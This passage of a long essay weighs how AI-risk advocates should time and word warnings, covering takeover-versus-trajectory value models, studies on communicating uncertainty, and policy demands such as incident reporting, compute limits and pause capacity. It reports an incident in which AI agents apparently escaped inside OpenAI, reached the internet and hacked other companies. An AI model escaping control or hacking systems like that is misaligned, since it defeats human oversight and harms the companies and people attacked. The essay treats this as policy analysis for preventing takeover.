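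Soares offers better evidence from seeking endorsements for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. They approached about seven national security professionals. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. People with only a slight connection to Soares and Yudkowsky, including the economist Ben Bernanke, also responded well. The drafter who had thought SB 1047 too controversial said the endorsements were "slightly breaking" their model of what Washington would accept, but added that bluntness working in 2025 did not prove it would have worked in 2023.

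MIRI's evidence comes from a selected group, as Soares partly acknowledges. Most elected officials and most people working in AI declined to comment, and famous strangers seldom replied. None of the members of Congress who praised the book in private would endorse it publicly at the time. An endorsement also carries much less political risk than a vote for a law that a large industry opposes. The responses show that a blunt warning did not make these readers dismiss its authors, but not how they would react to a second warning after several uneventful years.

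If Soares is right, holding back may be worth less to the Washington group than the simple model implies. The model assumes that a quiet group keeps its credibility and can use it later. But if officials come to know the group as people who want better paperwork, it may struggle to persuade them in 2035 that their lives are at stake, which would make b smaller. The group could follow Soares's advice without naming a year, by being completely open about the risk of extinction while admitting that it doesn't know when the danger will come.

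### Forethought's challenge

In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), Mia Taylor and the philosopher Will MacAskill agree that it matters how neglected and dangerous short timelines are. But they argue that people who consider only these factors overlook how good the future would be if they prevented an AI takeover. They call the work a rough research note and say they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions.

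Three scenarios can be compared, in which AI fully automates AI research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the 2027 scenario, one of today's leading American companies very probably builds transformative AI, and improvements in software drive rapid progress. The world looks much as it does now, with no binding international agreements on such AI. People working on AI safety have plenty of money but too little time to spend most of it well. By 2035, China may lead, other companies or a government project may have replaced today's leaders, and governments have had a decade to get used to AI. By 2045, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead. The safety community has had two more decades to learn and grow, but it may find the field crowded or the important decisions being made in China.

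Forethought divides the good people can do into two parts. It values the future on a scale from 0, for a future under AI takeover, to 1, for the best future people could achieve. Takeover impact is the reduction in the probability of an AI takeover, multiplied by the value of the future if there is no takeover. Trajectory impact is the improvement someone can make to a future without a takeover, multiplied by the probability of avoiding one. Preventing a small group from using AI to seize power is an example of trajectory work.

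In both formulas, work on one problem is worth more when the other is likely to be solved. Preventing an AI takeover is worth less if a dictator then controls the world, and a plan for fair government is worth less if AI is likely to take over anyway. Taylor and MacAskill therefore think a risky world is not automatically the best one to focus on.

They estimate that a future without a takeover is worth 30–50% more on the 2035 timeline than on the 2027 one, and 55–90% more than on the 2045 one. Compared with 2027, the 2035 timeline gives institutions more time to learn, and AI progress is likely to be slower once research is automated, which leaves more time to react. Timelines longer than 2035 give authoritarian governments, especially China's, a greater chance of shaping the future. They also prolong a period in which the risk of engineered pandemics and great-power war may be unusually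 high.

Suppose a researcher could reduce the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point if AI research is automated in 2035. On MacAskill's figures, the future is worth 0.068 in that scenario, so the work adds 0.01 × 0.068, or 0.00068. The future is worth 0.044 in the 2027 scenario, so the researcher would have to reduce risk by about 1.5 points to add as much. On Taylor's figures of 0.27 and 0.21, about 1.3 points would be enough. The researcher should therefore favour the 2027 scenario only if they can reduce risk there by more than 1.3 to 1.5 times as much.

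This comparison leaves out how likely each scenario is. If the researcher thinks 2035 is twice as likely as 2027, the required reduction doubles, to between 2.6 and 3.1 points. Someone who accepts the AI Futures Project's November forecast would adjust in the other direction.

Taylor and MacAskill find it plausible that well-informed researchers and policymakers who can start at once clear the 1.3–1.5 hurdle. They conclude that work to prevent takeover has the most leverage if AI is two to ten years away, with direct work having the most towards the short end of that range and funding towards the long end. Money is hard to spend well quickly because new organisations have to hire and train people. If progress is slower, donors may also be able to pay for large amounts of safety work by AI systems that humans can still control. For trajectory work, they tentatively favour focusing on timelines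 of more than ten years, because they expect the chance of avoiding a takeover to rise with time and are unsure whether the opportunities to improve the future will grow or shrink.

Taylor and MacAskill also expect a movement's resources to grow by 10–25% a year while it waits. The version of their note on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, explains that this figure draws on the record of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and that supplies much of the money and staff for AI safety. At those rates, resources would be two to six times as large after eight years. But of the $46 billion that donors had committed by 2021, $16.5 billion came from FTX, a cryptocurrency company that collapsed the following year. Taylor and MacAskill exclude that money from their growth calculation, and they recognise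 that a movement can also fizzle out or drift from its values.

### Which assumptions carry the estimates

The appendix to Forethought's note calculates the value of the future from four probabilities. Each is conditional on there being no AI takeover and on the outcomes in the rows above having gone well. The two authors made their estimates separately, and each cell lists estimates for 2027, 2035 and 2045, in that order.

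| Probability of | Taylor | MacAskill |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding control of nearly everything by fewer than 20 people | 76%, 80%, 75% | 80.1%, 86.5%, 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes, such as war or pandemics | 97%, 96%, 95% | 98.5%, 97%, 95.5% |
| Giving power to enough people with good enough values | 57%, 65%, 55% | 16%, 19.5%, 13.7% |
| Avoiding failures of moral reflection or of bargaining between value systems | 50%, 55%, 40% | 34.5%, 41.6%, 40.1% |
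| Published value of the future | 0.21, 0.27, 0.14 | 0.044, 0.068, 0.043 |

Taylor's estimate of the risk that a tiny group takes control falls only from about 24% for 2027 to about 20% by 2035, because a growing risk from China offsets most of the decline in the American risk. For 2027, Taylor gives the United States an 85% chance of gaining a lead large enough to dominate every rival, and a 22% risk of a coup if it does. That adds about 19 percentage points of risk, while China adds 5. By 2035, the American contribution falls to between 5 and 6 points and the Chinese one rises to 15.

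Together, concentrated power and other catastrophes therefore make 2035 only 4% better than 2027 on Taylor's figures and 6% better on MacAskill's. Most of the 30–50% comes from the rows on values and reflection, which alone make 2035 about 25% better on Taylor's figures and 47% better on MacAskill's. These rows are also the least certain. Taylor calls her numbers for both "illegible guesses", and MacAskill says he feels "particularly un-confident" about the row on reflection.

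The row on values includes a philosophical judgement as well as a forecast. MacAskill gives some weight to the view that only people who start out broadly sympathetic to utilitarianism (the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being) have good enough values, and he thinks these people are most likely to have influence in 2035. A reader who rejects that standard might see much less difference between the dates. If the bottom two probabilities were the same in 2027 and 2035, a researcher would prefer the short timeline if they could reduce risk just 1.04 to 1.06 times as much there as in the long one.

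The figure for 2045 also contains an arithmetic error. Taylor's four probabilities for that year multiply to 0.157, not the published 0.14. The corrected figure makes 2035 about 75% better than 2045 on her estimates, instead of 93%. The order of the dates stays the same, but Taylor and MacAskill say that with a slightly different model, or on a different day, they could easily have found that the short timeline had the most valuable future. They consider the idea of counting the value of the future more important than their numbers.

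### What this means for a campaign group

Taylor and MacAskill make no separate estimate for advocacy, but some of it resembles the direct work they want aimed at short timelines. A lobbyist who understands AI and already has access to a committee can start immediately. Taylor and MacAskill expect other political work to have more effect in 2035 or 2045, such as supporting candidates for state office who may later hold national office, or reaching students before they choose careers. The Washington group might therefore assign its experienced lobbyists to short timelines and put more of its money and training toward long ones, without having to agree on a single date.

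Their estimates can also go into the break-even formula. With equal stakes, the threshold was 23% for a group that next needs its credibility in 2035. If the group can reduce takeover risk by the same amount in either world but the later future is worth 30–50% more, the threshold rises to about 28–32%. If the later future is worth that much more but the alarm can reduce risk by twice as much in the short world, because so few other people have prepared, the threshold falls to about 16–19%. If lost credibility never recovers, these two ranges become 44–48% and 28–32%.

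Forethought's correction therefore matters, but it is fairly small compared with the uncertainty about neglect, on which the guesses Cotton-Barratt collected differed by a factor of twenty. The correction weakens the claim that short timelines obviously deserve priority, but the case for acting early still largely holds for people who can use their influence now.

The case for acting early is weaker if AI comes very soon. Taylor and MacAskill's range of two to ten years, counted from January 2026, begins in 2028. If AI automates its own research during 2027, a campaign that starts that year may have only months before the decisive events, and a law needs time to pass and take effect. Raising the alarm has the most leverage if AI comes soon enough that few others have prepared, but late enough for Congress to act. A group that expects AI within months may do better to seek emergency action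 from officials and companies than to campaign for a new law.

A campaign that wins a pause also changes when advanced AI arrives. Forethought's estimates do not show that this would move the world from the 2027 scenario to the more valuable 2035 one. They describe worlds in which AI took longer, often because it was harder to build, and a harder problem also tends to mean slower progress after automation. A pause would give governments and researchers more time to prepare, but it might not slow progress after automation, especially if chips and ideas kept improving during the ban.

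## The case for protecting credibility, and how warnings are worded

Advocates who want the Washington group to hold back in 2027 are mostly worried about how the same offices will receive it in the 2030s. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, described this worry in 2023. Many of the best-known AI scientists and company heads had recently signed warnings about extinction, and political leaders around the world were promising to examine the danger. Ó hÉigeartaigh admired the campaign but feared it had been "too successful too soon".

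He thought AI able to threaten human existence was most likely more than ten years away, and perhaps more than 20 or 30. News coverage made it sound closer, and colleagues outside the field often told him they expected it soon. If he was right, people would spend the next few years enjoying the benefits of AI and living with the everyday harms that AI ethics researchers warn about, and nothing would come close to causing human extinction. By 2028 the alarm of 2023 would start to look a bit silly. He compared it to *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book about the exhaustion of the planet's resources that many people now remember as a failed prophecy. But in his scenario, the danger would also start to become acute around 2028. Advocates would then need leaders to act together, and those leaders would remember how foolish the last ones to speak up had looked.

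Ó hÉigeartaigh did not call the 2023 campaign a mistake, and thought it might prove necessary even if advanced AI was decades away. But he wanted advocates to prepare for a loss of credibility if it didn't arrive soon. He advised them to admit that nobody knows the date and that it may well be more than a decade off, and then to explain why the subject can't wait: advanced AI could arrive early, choices made now will have lasting effects, and the problems need far more work. He also advised them not to antagonise AI ethics researchers, who were quite likely to look right in five years, and to join them in pressing for measures both groups wanted, such as outside evaluation of AI models and rules on licensing and liability.

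Finally, he advised planning for the embarrassment of politicians who had spoken up, which the break-even formula leaves out. A senator who repeats the Washington group's warning at a hearing also loses standing if it doesn't come true, and she may refuse to publicly support the group again even if she still trusts it.

### Would anyone remember it as a false alarm?

One reader replied that even if transformative AI were 20 or 30 years away, AI would still be doing impressive things in 2033, and people would sense that more was coming. Few would accuse advocates from 2023 of crying wolf, because ten years is not long and the technology would look more important than ever. Ó hÉigeartaigh called this a strong counter-argument and thought it plausible or even likely.

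Another reader doubted that politics would work that way. Impressive AI is mostly useful AI, the reader argued, and people who benefit from it every day without seeing a disaster will be less willing to believe one is coming. Some will complain that the "doomers" delayed something wonderful. If AI does cause visible trouble, people may be angry about lost jobs and misinformation, and the resulting laws may do little about loss of control. The first side replied that AI used every day would keep causing harm that people noticed, and cited a chatbot that had apparently played a part in a suicide.

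The optimists have been right about the technology so far. AI has kept improving since 2023, even though Kokotajlo said in November 2025 that progress was somewhat slower than in the *AI 2027* scenario. But a committee in 2028 can take AI very seriously and still discount the people who told it that everyone might be dead by then. Progress protects the credibility of a group that warned AI would become powerful much more than that of a group that warned of a catastrophe by a certain year. It also gives more companies and voters a reason to oppose regulation.

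The writer Katja Grace thinks people are too afraid of this kind of embarrassment. On her blog, worldspiritsockpuppet, she notes that the boy in the fable lied, whereas people now use "crying wolf" for anyone who openly worries about something that turns out fine. She would accept up to 99 false alarms to stop one disaster a hundred times worse than a false alarm. Like the usual rule for weather warnings, this assumes that people keep responding after false alarms.

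### Ord's version

Toby Ord made the argument again in his 2026 essay for Forethought, after *AI 2027* had given the public a specific year to remember. He expects the field to lose some credibility when 2027 passes, because most listeners think they can start complaining once a named year arrives and the event hasn't happened.

Ord then imagines AI arriving in 2035. By then, unemployment from AI may have reached double digits, the public could feel very strongly about AI, and politicians might accept regulation that is unthinkable now. But people who work on catastrophic risk may have lost much of their influence, because so many years have passed without the effects they talked about. Ord's advice to them therefore includes being less willing to say things that would make their position seem discredited if AI comes late.

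This advice concerns dates more than tone. In the same list, Ord tells people to be less willing to compromise their values to please the current leaders of companies and governments, since those leaders may be gone by 2035. A group could follow his advice and still be as blunt about extinction as Nate Soares would like. Ord also rejects waiting for the uncertainty to resolve, because he expects it to last until the events are happening, when only crude responses will be possible.

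Ord's best-known example of patience is writing a book, which he thinks needs about five years to have a real effect, counting the time to plan it, sell it to a publisher, write it, print it and let it spread. He gives transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years, so a book started now keeps 80% of the value it would have with no deadline. After publishing *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, he assumed there was no time for another, but he now thinks he gave that argument too much weight. He guesses that people whose best option takes five to ten years to have an effect should stick with it about half the time, since a best option is often several times better than the next one. He accepts that direct work on AI safety is more neglected now than it will be later, and that this can matter more than the risk of finishing too late.

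The 80% figure depends on Ord's forecast. Under Kokotajlo's March 2026 forecast, a five-year project keeps a little under half its value. Under the November forecasts, the 35–65% chance that AI arrives before 2028 removes that share of the value, and the chance of arrival in later years removes more. Credibility with a congressional committee loses value in the same way, because a group gains nothing from protecting it if AI arrives before the group uses it.

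### Setting a date to reconsider

Some people think advocates will never admit that an alarm has failed unless they commit to a test beforehand. In June 2025, a writer on LessWrong, a forum where people have long debated AI risk, proposed such a test in *Consider chilling out in 2028*. The writer suggested that if the situation still felt "basically like it does today" in January 2028, the community should stop and seriously reconsider its focus on doom. The writer compared this to a stop-loss order, an investor's standing instruction to sell if a price falls to a set level.

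The writer complains that the danger always seems to be growing and just ahead. Fear is useful to people trapped in a burning house, but if the house is sinking into quicksand over decades, frightening everyone inside leaves them exhausted and no safer. The writer, though unsure, also speculates that some of the fear comes from old emotional pain. If *AI 2027* turns out wrong, its believers could excuse the error by arguing that the publicity changed the outcome, and carry on as before.

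The first commenter objected that 2028 was the wrong year for the test. Most people he knew with fairly short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 was the most likely period, so an uneventful 2028 would be consistent with about 80% of the recorded predictions. Other commenters on *Consider chilling out in 2028* suggested 2032 or 2034, because they expected the growth in computing power for AI to slow around 2030 if transformative AI had not arrived. One proposed watching for an earlier sign, such as whether companies in 2027 and 2028 commit to building training systems that draw five gigawatts of power. Another thought it was backwards to work flat out now and relax in 2028, since people should work hardest as the end gets near.

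One reader pointed out that outsiders never see this spread of opinion. They mostly hear the best-publicized forecasts, which named 2027 or years close to it. The first commenter agreed that coverage was biased towards very short timelines. He thought this was reasonable, because an early arrival is what requires action now, but he still expected many people to conclude that the field had confidently predicted AI within a few years. If so, they will judge the field by whether AI arrives by 2027 or 2028, even if its members settle on a different date among themselves.

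If top-expert-level AI hasn't arrived by the start of 2028, how much people should change their minds depends on the forecast they are testing. Suppose someone thinks the AI Futures Project and a sceptic are equally likely to have the better forecast, and the sceptic gives such AI a 5% chance of arriving before 2028. Earlier in 2026, Kokotajlo put the chance at about 20%. If the AI doesn't arrive, the probability that his forecast was the better one falls from 50% to 46%, which gives little reason to change course. With a forecast of 50%, in the middle of the team's November range, it falls to 34%. The commenter's objection was right in June 2025, but 2028 has become a fairer test for people who have adopted the November forecast. The writer's other condition, that January 2028 feels like June 2025, is now less useful because AI had already changed so much by late 2026 that the condition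 is very unlikely to be met.

### Why *AI 2027* named that year

*AI 2027* could have avoided much of this with a later year in its title, or no year at all. Kokotajlo's median for AI that beats top experts at nearly everything had been 2027 since late 2022, according to the AI Futures Project, and the team started its first draft in January 2024. In February 2025, two months before publication, he moved his median to 2028. His co-author Eli Lifland's median at publication was 2031. In AXRP's *50* (2026), the fiftieth episode of a podcast about AI safety research, Lifland explained that moving the story by a year or two would have taken a lot of rewriting. Nearly everyone on the team still saw 2027 as one of the most likely years.

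A reader of Ord's essay told Lifland that it felt a bit disingenuous for the scenario to use the most likely year when the authors' medians were later. Lifland saw nothing wrong with this as long as the year fell roughly between the 15th and 85th percentiles and the authors were open about it. Someone else compared the scenario to a project plan. A person who adds up the steps may get four months but still expect the project to take six, because something always goes wrong. A step-by-step story leaves out most of the delays nobody can foresee, so it tends to end before the author's median.

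That explains the story's pace better than its title. The team had surveyed its members on names, and the options included "What 2027 Looks Like", "Crunchtime 2027" and "What Superintelligence Looks Like", though even the last came with a web address that contained 2027. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's co-author, later said that the title traded credibility in 2027 for a short-term gain, to the detriment of more cooperative people. He had not complained at the time because he expected no one to listen. One of the scenario's authors replied that they would probably have changed the title if he had complained.

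Defenders of the title "AI 2027" doubt that a duller one would have reached as many people. Lifland told AXRP that the name drew more attention to the date than the team expected. He thought many readers had rightly moved towards believing that AI could come quickly, while others fixated on 2027 itself. Another commenter argued that the exact year would hardly matter. If AI is clearly not an ordinary technology by the end of 2027, nobody will object to the title, and if it is still ordinary, "AI 2029" would have fared no better. This seems right in those two cases. It is less convincing if AI in 2028 is astonishing but still under control, because an opponent could then truthfully tell a committee that the year has passed and the takeover hasn't happened.

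The year also made the team's later revisions look larger than they were. Several newspapers compared 2027, which had been the most likely year, with the new medians. Kokotajlo's median had moved by only two to three years between April 2025 and January 2026, from 2028 to the end of 2030.

Listeners can infer a date from a warning that doesn't state one. Yudkowsky says he doesn't know when AI will become dangerous. A critic answered that he had still implied a date, through a remark about children not living to see kindergarten and a bet that runs to 2030.

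### Does hedging cost urgency?

One advocate of urgent action has argued that politicians will not move quickly if every warning is hedged, because people don't talk that way in everyday politics, let alone in emergencies. He suggested putting the details in longer documents for anyone who wants them. In his view, only technical experts think less of a speaker for being overconfident, not the voters and officials who matter now. The person he was answering thought that some embarrassing failed predictions were inevitable, and that careful wording would at least make it harder for opponents to use them.

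A reader asked Ord what to tell friends who wanted to know when the AI apocalypse was coming. The reader had tried "between 2030 and 2040", but people found it pathetically vague. Ord admitted he didn't know the best answer, but suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule out AI arriving before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. Scientists usually stay quiet until the evidence is strong, but Ord thought this was wrong in this case because policymakers need whatever partial evidence there is.

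Psychologists have tested whether people trust a source less when it admits uncertainty, which is part of the disagreement. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website. In the first, 1,122 people read a figure for British unemployment, India's tiger population or global warming. One group saw only the figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. A second also saw a range, "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000". A third read that there was some uncertainty and that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower".

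The vague sentence reduced trust much more than the range did. Across the four online experiments, the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and trust in its source by 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. The vague sentence lowered them by 0.55 and 0.21. (Psychologists usually call 0.2 a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.) The pattern held for immigration figures, regardless of people's views on immigration. On the BBC site, 1,531 readers answered questions about a real news story. Those who saw "between 3.7% and 4.1%" beside the unemployment rate thought the figure was less certain, but they trusted it and the statisticians behind it just as much.

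In the experiments, adding the word "estimated" to a number had no effect on trust, apparently because readers didn't take it as a sign of uncertainty. An advocate who says "an estimated 2030" has therefore probably not hedged. Giving a range lowered trust in the number only when the range was printed without a central figure. This conflicts with Ord's advice, because the central figure that makes a range more believable is also the year that people will remember.

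Unemployment figures describe the present, and people might judge an uncertain forecast more harshly. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) tested this during the COVID-19 pandemic in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*. Their first study included 10,519 people in 12 countries. Giving a range for the share of older patients needing hospital care lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale and had no clear effect on trust in the source. A vague statement of uncertainty lowered trust in the number by 0.26 points and trust in the source by 0.12.

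Their second study showed 2,309 people in Britain either the previous week's average daily deaths or a projection for the week ahead. The projection was 591 deaths a day, and some people also saw a range of 371 to 1,081. Adding a range made no significant difference to trust in either figure or in the people who produced it. The vague statement again lowered trust in the number, but this time not in its source. Admitting uncertainty did not raise trust in either study, though Kerr and colleagues note that it had done so in some earlier work on earthquake and climate projections. They also cite a COVID-19 experiment in which people who saw projected deaths as a range expressed less trust in scientists generally than people who saw a single number.

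These findings may be mixed partly because trust combines several judgements. *What Affects Perceived Trustworthiness of Online Medical Information* (2024) cites work by Johnson and Slovic in which admitting uncertainty could make a source seem more honest but, to some people, less competent. People also tend to trust experts less when half of them assert a danger and half deny it than when all of them agree that the matter is uncertain, according to research summarised in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a 2019 review. Five advocacy groups that each give Congress a different year may therefore be trusted less than five that give the same wide range.

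In all these experiments, people judged a statement before anyone knew whether it was right. The Washington group needs to know what happens afterwards, which LeClerc and Joslyn tested with weather forecasts. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* (2025) describes a vaccine study by Batteux and colleagues that came close to the group's situation. People first read a message that described how well COVID-19 vaccines worked in either certain or uncertain terms. Admitting uncertainty did not necessarily reduce their trust. When they then learned that the vaccines worked less well than the message had claimed, trust in the government representative generally fell, but less among those who had read the uncertain version. This counts against the idea that only experts punish overconfidence.

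The evidence is much weaker on urgency, because these studies measured trust, and a legislator can fully trust a forecast and still not act on it. The ranges were also narrow compared with those in AI forecasts. The unemployment range ran 5% either side of the central figure, whereas Ord's 80% interval for transformative AI runs from 3 years to 100. Van der Bles and colleagues found that doubling the width of a range barely changed how uncertain people thought the number was, but that finding may not apply to a committee considering a range that spans 97 years.

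### One warning in three wordings

Suppose the Washington group believes in 2027 that there is a 30% chance that AI able to escape human control will exist by the end of 2029. A legislator thinks the group is as likely to be right as a sceptic who puts the chance at 2%. No such AI exists by the end of 2029, and the legislator revises that opinion based only on what each side predicted.

| What the group said in 2027 | Chance the legislator heard | Probability that the group was the better guide, January 2030 |
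|---|---|---|
| "AI that can escape human control will be here by the end of 2029." | 95% | 5% |
| "AI that can escape human control could be here soon, though the timing is uncertain." | Anywhere from 10% to 60% | 48% to 29% |
| "There is a 30% chance that AI able to escape human control will be here by the end of 2029, and a 70% chance that it will take longer." | 30% | 42% |

With the first wording, the group loses nine-tenths of its standing with this legislator. The second gives opponents no date to quote, but the loss depends on what the legislator took "soon" to mean, and the experiments suggest that vague uncertainty also reduces trust somewhat when the warning is given. With the third, the group loses about a sixth of its standing.

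If we add these losses to the earlier model, and assume equal stakes, no recovery and that silence achieves nothing if AI comes early, silence is worth 0.70. The first wording is worth only 0.37, even if it is as effective as an alarm can be. The third is worth 0.88 if it moves Congress just as much. Hedging may weaken a warning, but silence becomes the better choice only if the third wording loses more than 60% of the first wording's effect.

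A real legislator won't do this arithmetic, and may never see the whole sentence. A newspaper might shorten the third wording to "AI could escape control by 2029, group warns", which is close to the first. The group can make that harder by putting the 70% first, as in "Such AI will probably not arrive by 2029, but there is a 30% chance that it will."

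## The case for demands that hold whenever AI arrives

The Washington group could also stop guessing the year and ask for measures that would be useful in both 2028 and 2040. Some campaigners for a pause think advocates already know enough to act and that forecasts get far more attention than they deserve. In their view, a plan that has to change whenever a new model comes out is too fragile. They have seen people drop projects that would have peaked in 2029, spend months looking for something faster, and end up with something worse. Others reply that advocates don't yet know which measures would work, and that careful forecasts have won the attention of officials who would otherwise be busy with other problems.

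The group can choose requests that make sense whether AI comes early or late, without settling that argument. A request that names no date is hard to portray as a false alarm, so R in the break-even formula stays close to 1, and the group keeps most of its credibility if AI comes late. If AI comes early, though, such a request may achieve less than a full alarm. Such requests include reporting rules, commitments that take effect only when AI reaches a measured capability, preparations for a halt, and alliances with people who worry about the harm AI does today.

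### Reporting from inside the companies

Outsiders learned late about the most serious AI incident of 2026. According to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), AI agents started breaking loose inside OpenAI in May, soon reached the internet, and began hacking other companies in July. OpenAI gave a partial account at the end of that month, and in August it emerged that events had been much worse than the first announcements implied. If OpenAI noticed the first escapes when they happened, Congress could have learned of them about two months earlier under a law requiring disclosure within a week. Two months is a sixth of the time left for someone who expects AI to automate its own research within a year.

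Dario Amodei now supports a rule of this kind. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that companies must improve their models more slowly. In a sequel published on 30 November, he proposed that companies assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and publicly disclose serious incidents. He also wants mandatory outside testing, and independent evaluators inside each company with roughly the access of an employee. Covering internal use matters because the May escapes happened inside a company, where a rule about product launches would not have applied.

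People with very different forecasts support these measures. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) backed all of them on behalf of the AI Futures Project, which expects transformative AI soon. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, but their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* lists incident reporting and whistleblower protection among the measures that would help whatever AI turns out to be.

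Narayanan and Kapoor want to strengthen society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it, an approach they call resilience. They recommend it because policymakers cannot tell which forecast is right. They oppose trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands, since that concentrates power and creates single points of failure. But some resilience measures depend on the forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor favour competition and the open release of models, and acknowledge that these could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. A group that takes short timelines seriously can adopt their early-warning systems and defences against cyberattacks without supporting competition or open release.

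If AI arrives late, reporting rules give regulators a decade of records and give the group a reason to stay in touch with regulators. The rules can also become mere paperwork, which was Nate Soares's complaint about annual safety reports. If Congress defines "serious incident" with the AI agents of 2027 in mind, the definition may not cover the failures of 2035, so an agency needs the power to revise it.

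### Commitments with a trigger

A conditional demand is a policy request that takes effect only when AI meets a stated trigger. Holden Karnofsky, who has long worked on AI risk as a funder and researcher, described the idea in a 2024 paper on "if-then commitments" for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. A company promises to have specified protections in place if its model gains a specified dangerous capability, and to delay the model if they aren't ready. In Karnofsky's main example, the capability is guiding a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. A sceptic who thinks no model will do this for 20 years can accept the commitment, because they would expect it to require almost nothing until then. The advocacy group can ask Congress to make the commitment binding without saying when the capability will arrive.

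Amodei's waiting period works in a similar way. A company that develops a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models. The faster a company advances, the larger the share of its development cycle the wait takes up. A 90-day wait is about an eighth of the cycle if the company makes such an advance every two years, and all of it if it makes one every three months. The company could keep using its older models for research during the wait, so the delay to AI progress would be smaller than these fractions suggest.

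Lifland estimates that if the 60–90 day rule began in January 2027 and covered every incremental improvement, which he calls a generous assumption, it would delay a superhuman AI researcher by a median of about two months. It would delay AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Amodei has committed Anthropic to try a 14-day wait, which would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress. Lifland considers the estimates highly uncertain and wants a longer wait.

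The hard part is choosing the trigger. Campaigners have often chosen the amount of computation used to train a model, as in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), because inspectors can measure it before anyone knows what the model can do. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitor those above 10²². It estimates that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the limit. A legislator who has used such models for a year without disaster will think this limit far too low. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, and that setting the limit too high would be a much worse error than setting it too low.

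The same limit can later become too high. Suppose better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year. After five years, a training run of 10²⁴ operations would produce a model as capable as one that had first required about 2.4 × 10²⁶. A limit that seemed far too strict in 2027 could let through dangerous models in 2032, unless someone kept lowering it.

Measuring what a model can do avoids this problem, but the tests may detect a capability only after the company has trained the model and started using it. The results will also be open to dispute. Lifland thinks the government should be able to block dangerous models, but he doubts it can do so without contested judgement calls, because the science of risk assessment is so primitive. His group would rather limit the computing power that companies can use for AI research, which doesn't require proof that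 a particular model is dangerous.

### Building the capacity to halt

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, added that people must build the tools before they need them. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) calls the ability to pace development "capability restraint" and treats it as one of three things safe development depends on, along with progress in safety and the ability to judge risk.

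Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, describe how most of this would work. The United States and China would lead a coalition that locates existing AI chips, tracks new ones and checks what people use them for. Outside monitored facilities, nobody could keep more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide, about $500,000 worth in 2025. The coalition would also restrict research that makes AI more capable or verification harder. They admit that the political will does not exist, and propose to build up to the full agreement in stages. They want the measures ready for when leaders become willing to act.

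*Is a "Hardwired Pause" of AI Possible?* (Weinberg, 2026) summarises a Berkeley group's report on enforcing a pause through hardware. The report concludes that a pause of at least a decade is feasible if world leaders would prefer one as long as others also paused. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train advanced models and gradually replace existing ones with chips that can only run approved models. This plan suits long timelines better than short ones. If dangerous systems are a year away, the existing chips are enough to build them, and only inspections or a shutdown could help in time.

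Even people with long timelines have a reason to start now, because the capacity to track chips and inspect AI training gets harder to build over time. Scher and colleagues expect chips to spread and bottlenecks in their supply chain to loosen, and a new way of training AI could also make inspections fail. A chip register that Congress sets up in 2027 would be useful whether timelines are short or long, and waiting until 2034 might mean having to cover far more owners.

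However, people who agree to build the tools may not agree to use them. Amodei signed the July statement and still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes the policy writer Dean Ball as saying that he and most of the signatories he knows have in mind a temporary slowdown, to a pace still much faster than today's. So a group that wins the capacity to halt would still have to persuade Congress to use it, probably in a hurry. Asking for the capacity first delays the point at which the group must rely on its credibility, so what it says in the meantime matters more.

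### A pause that one company starts alone

The group could also ask a company to stop first. In autumn 2026, Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, published an essay against what he called "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness" (SURA). He used the term for the view that safety-minded companies and countries must stop, and their employees must quit, whether or not anyone else does, with no plan for what happens if the race continues.

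Mowshowitz (2026) summarises Alexander's argument in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Alexander's Plan A is a global pause, which he prefers but thinks unlikely. Plan C covers everything else, and he expects many of the worlds that survive to do so through it. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, describes Plan C in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). The safety-minded companies build as large a lead as they can, pause when AI is about to become dangerous, use the lead to make it safe, and release it just before their rivals catch up. If the most careful companies quit now, nobody could do this. Alexander's advice to campaign for the global pause without wrecking Plan C is therefore also a hedge.

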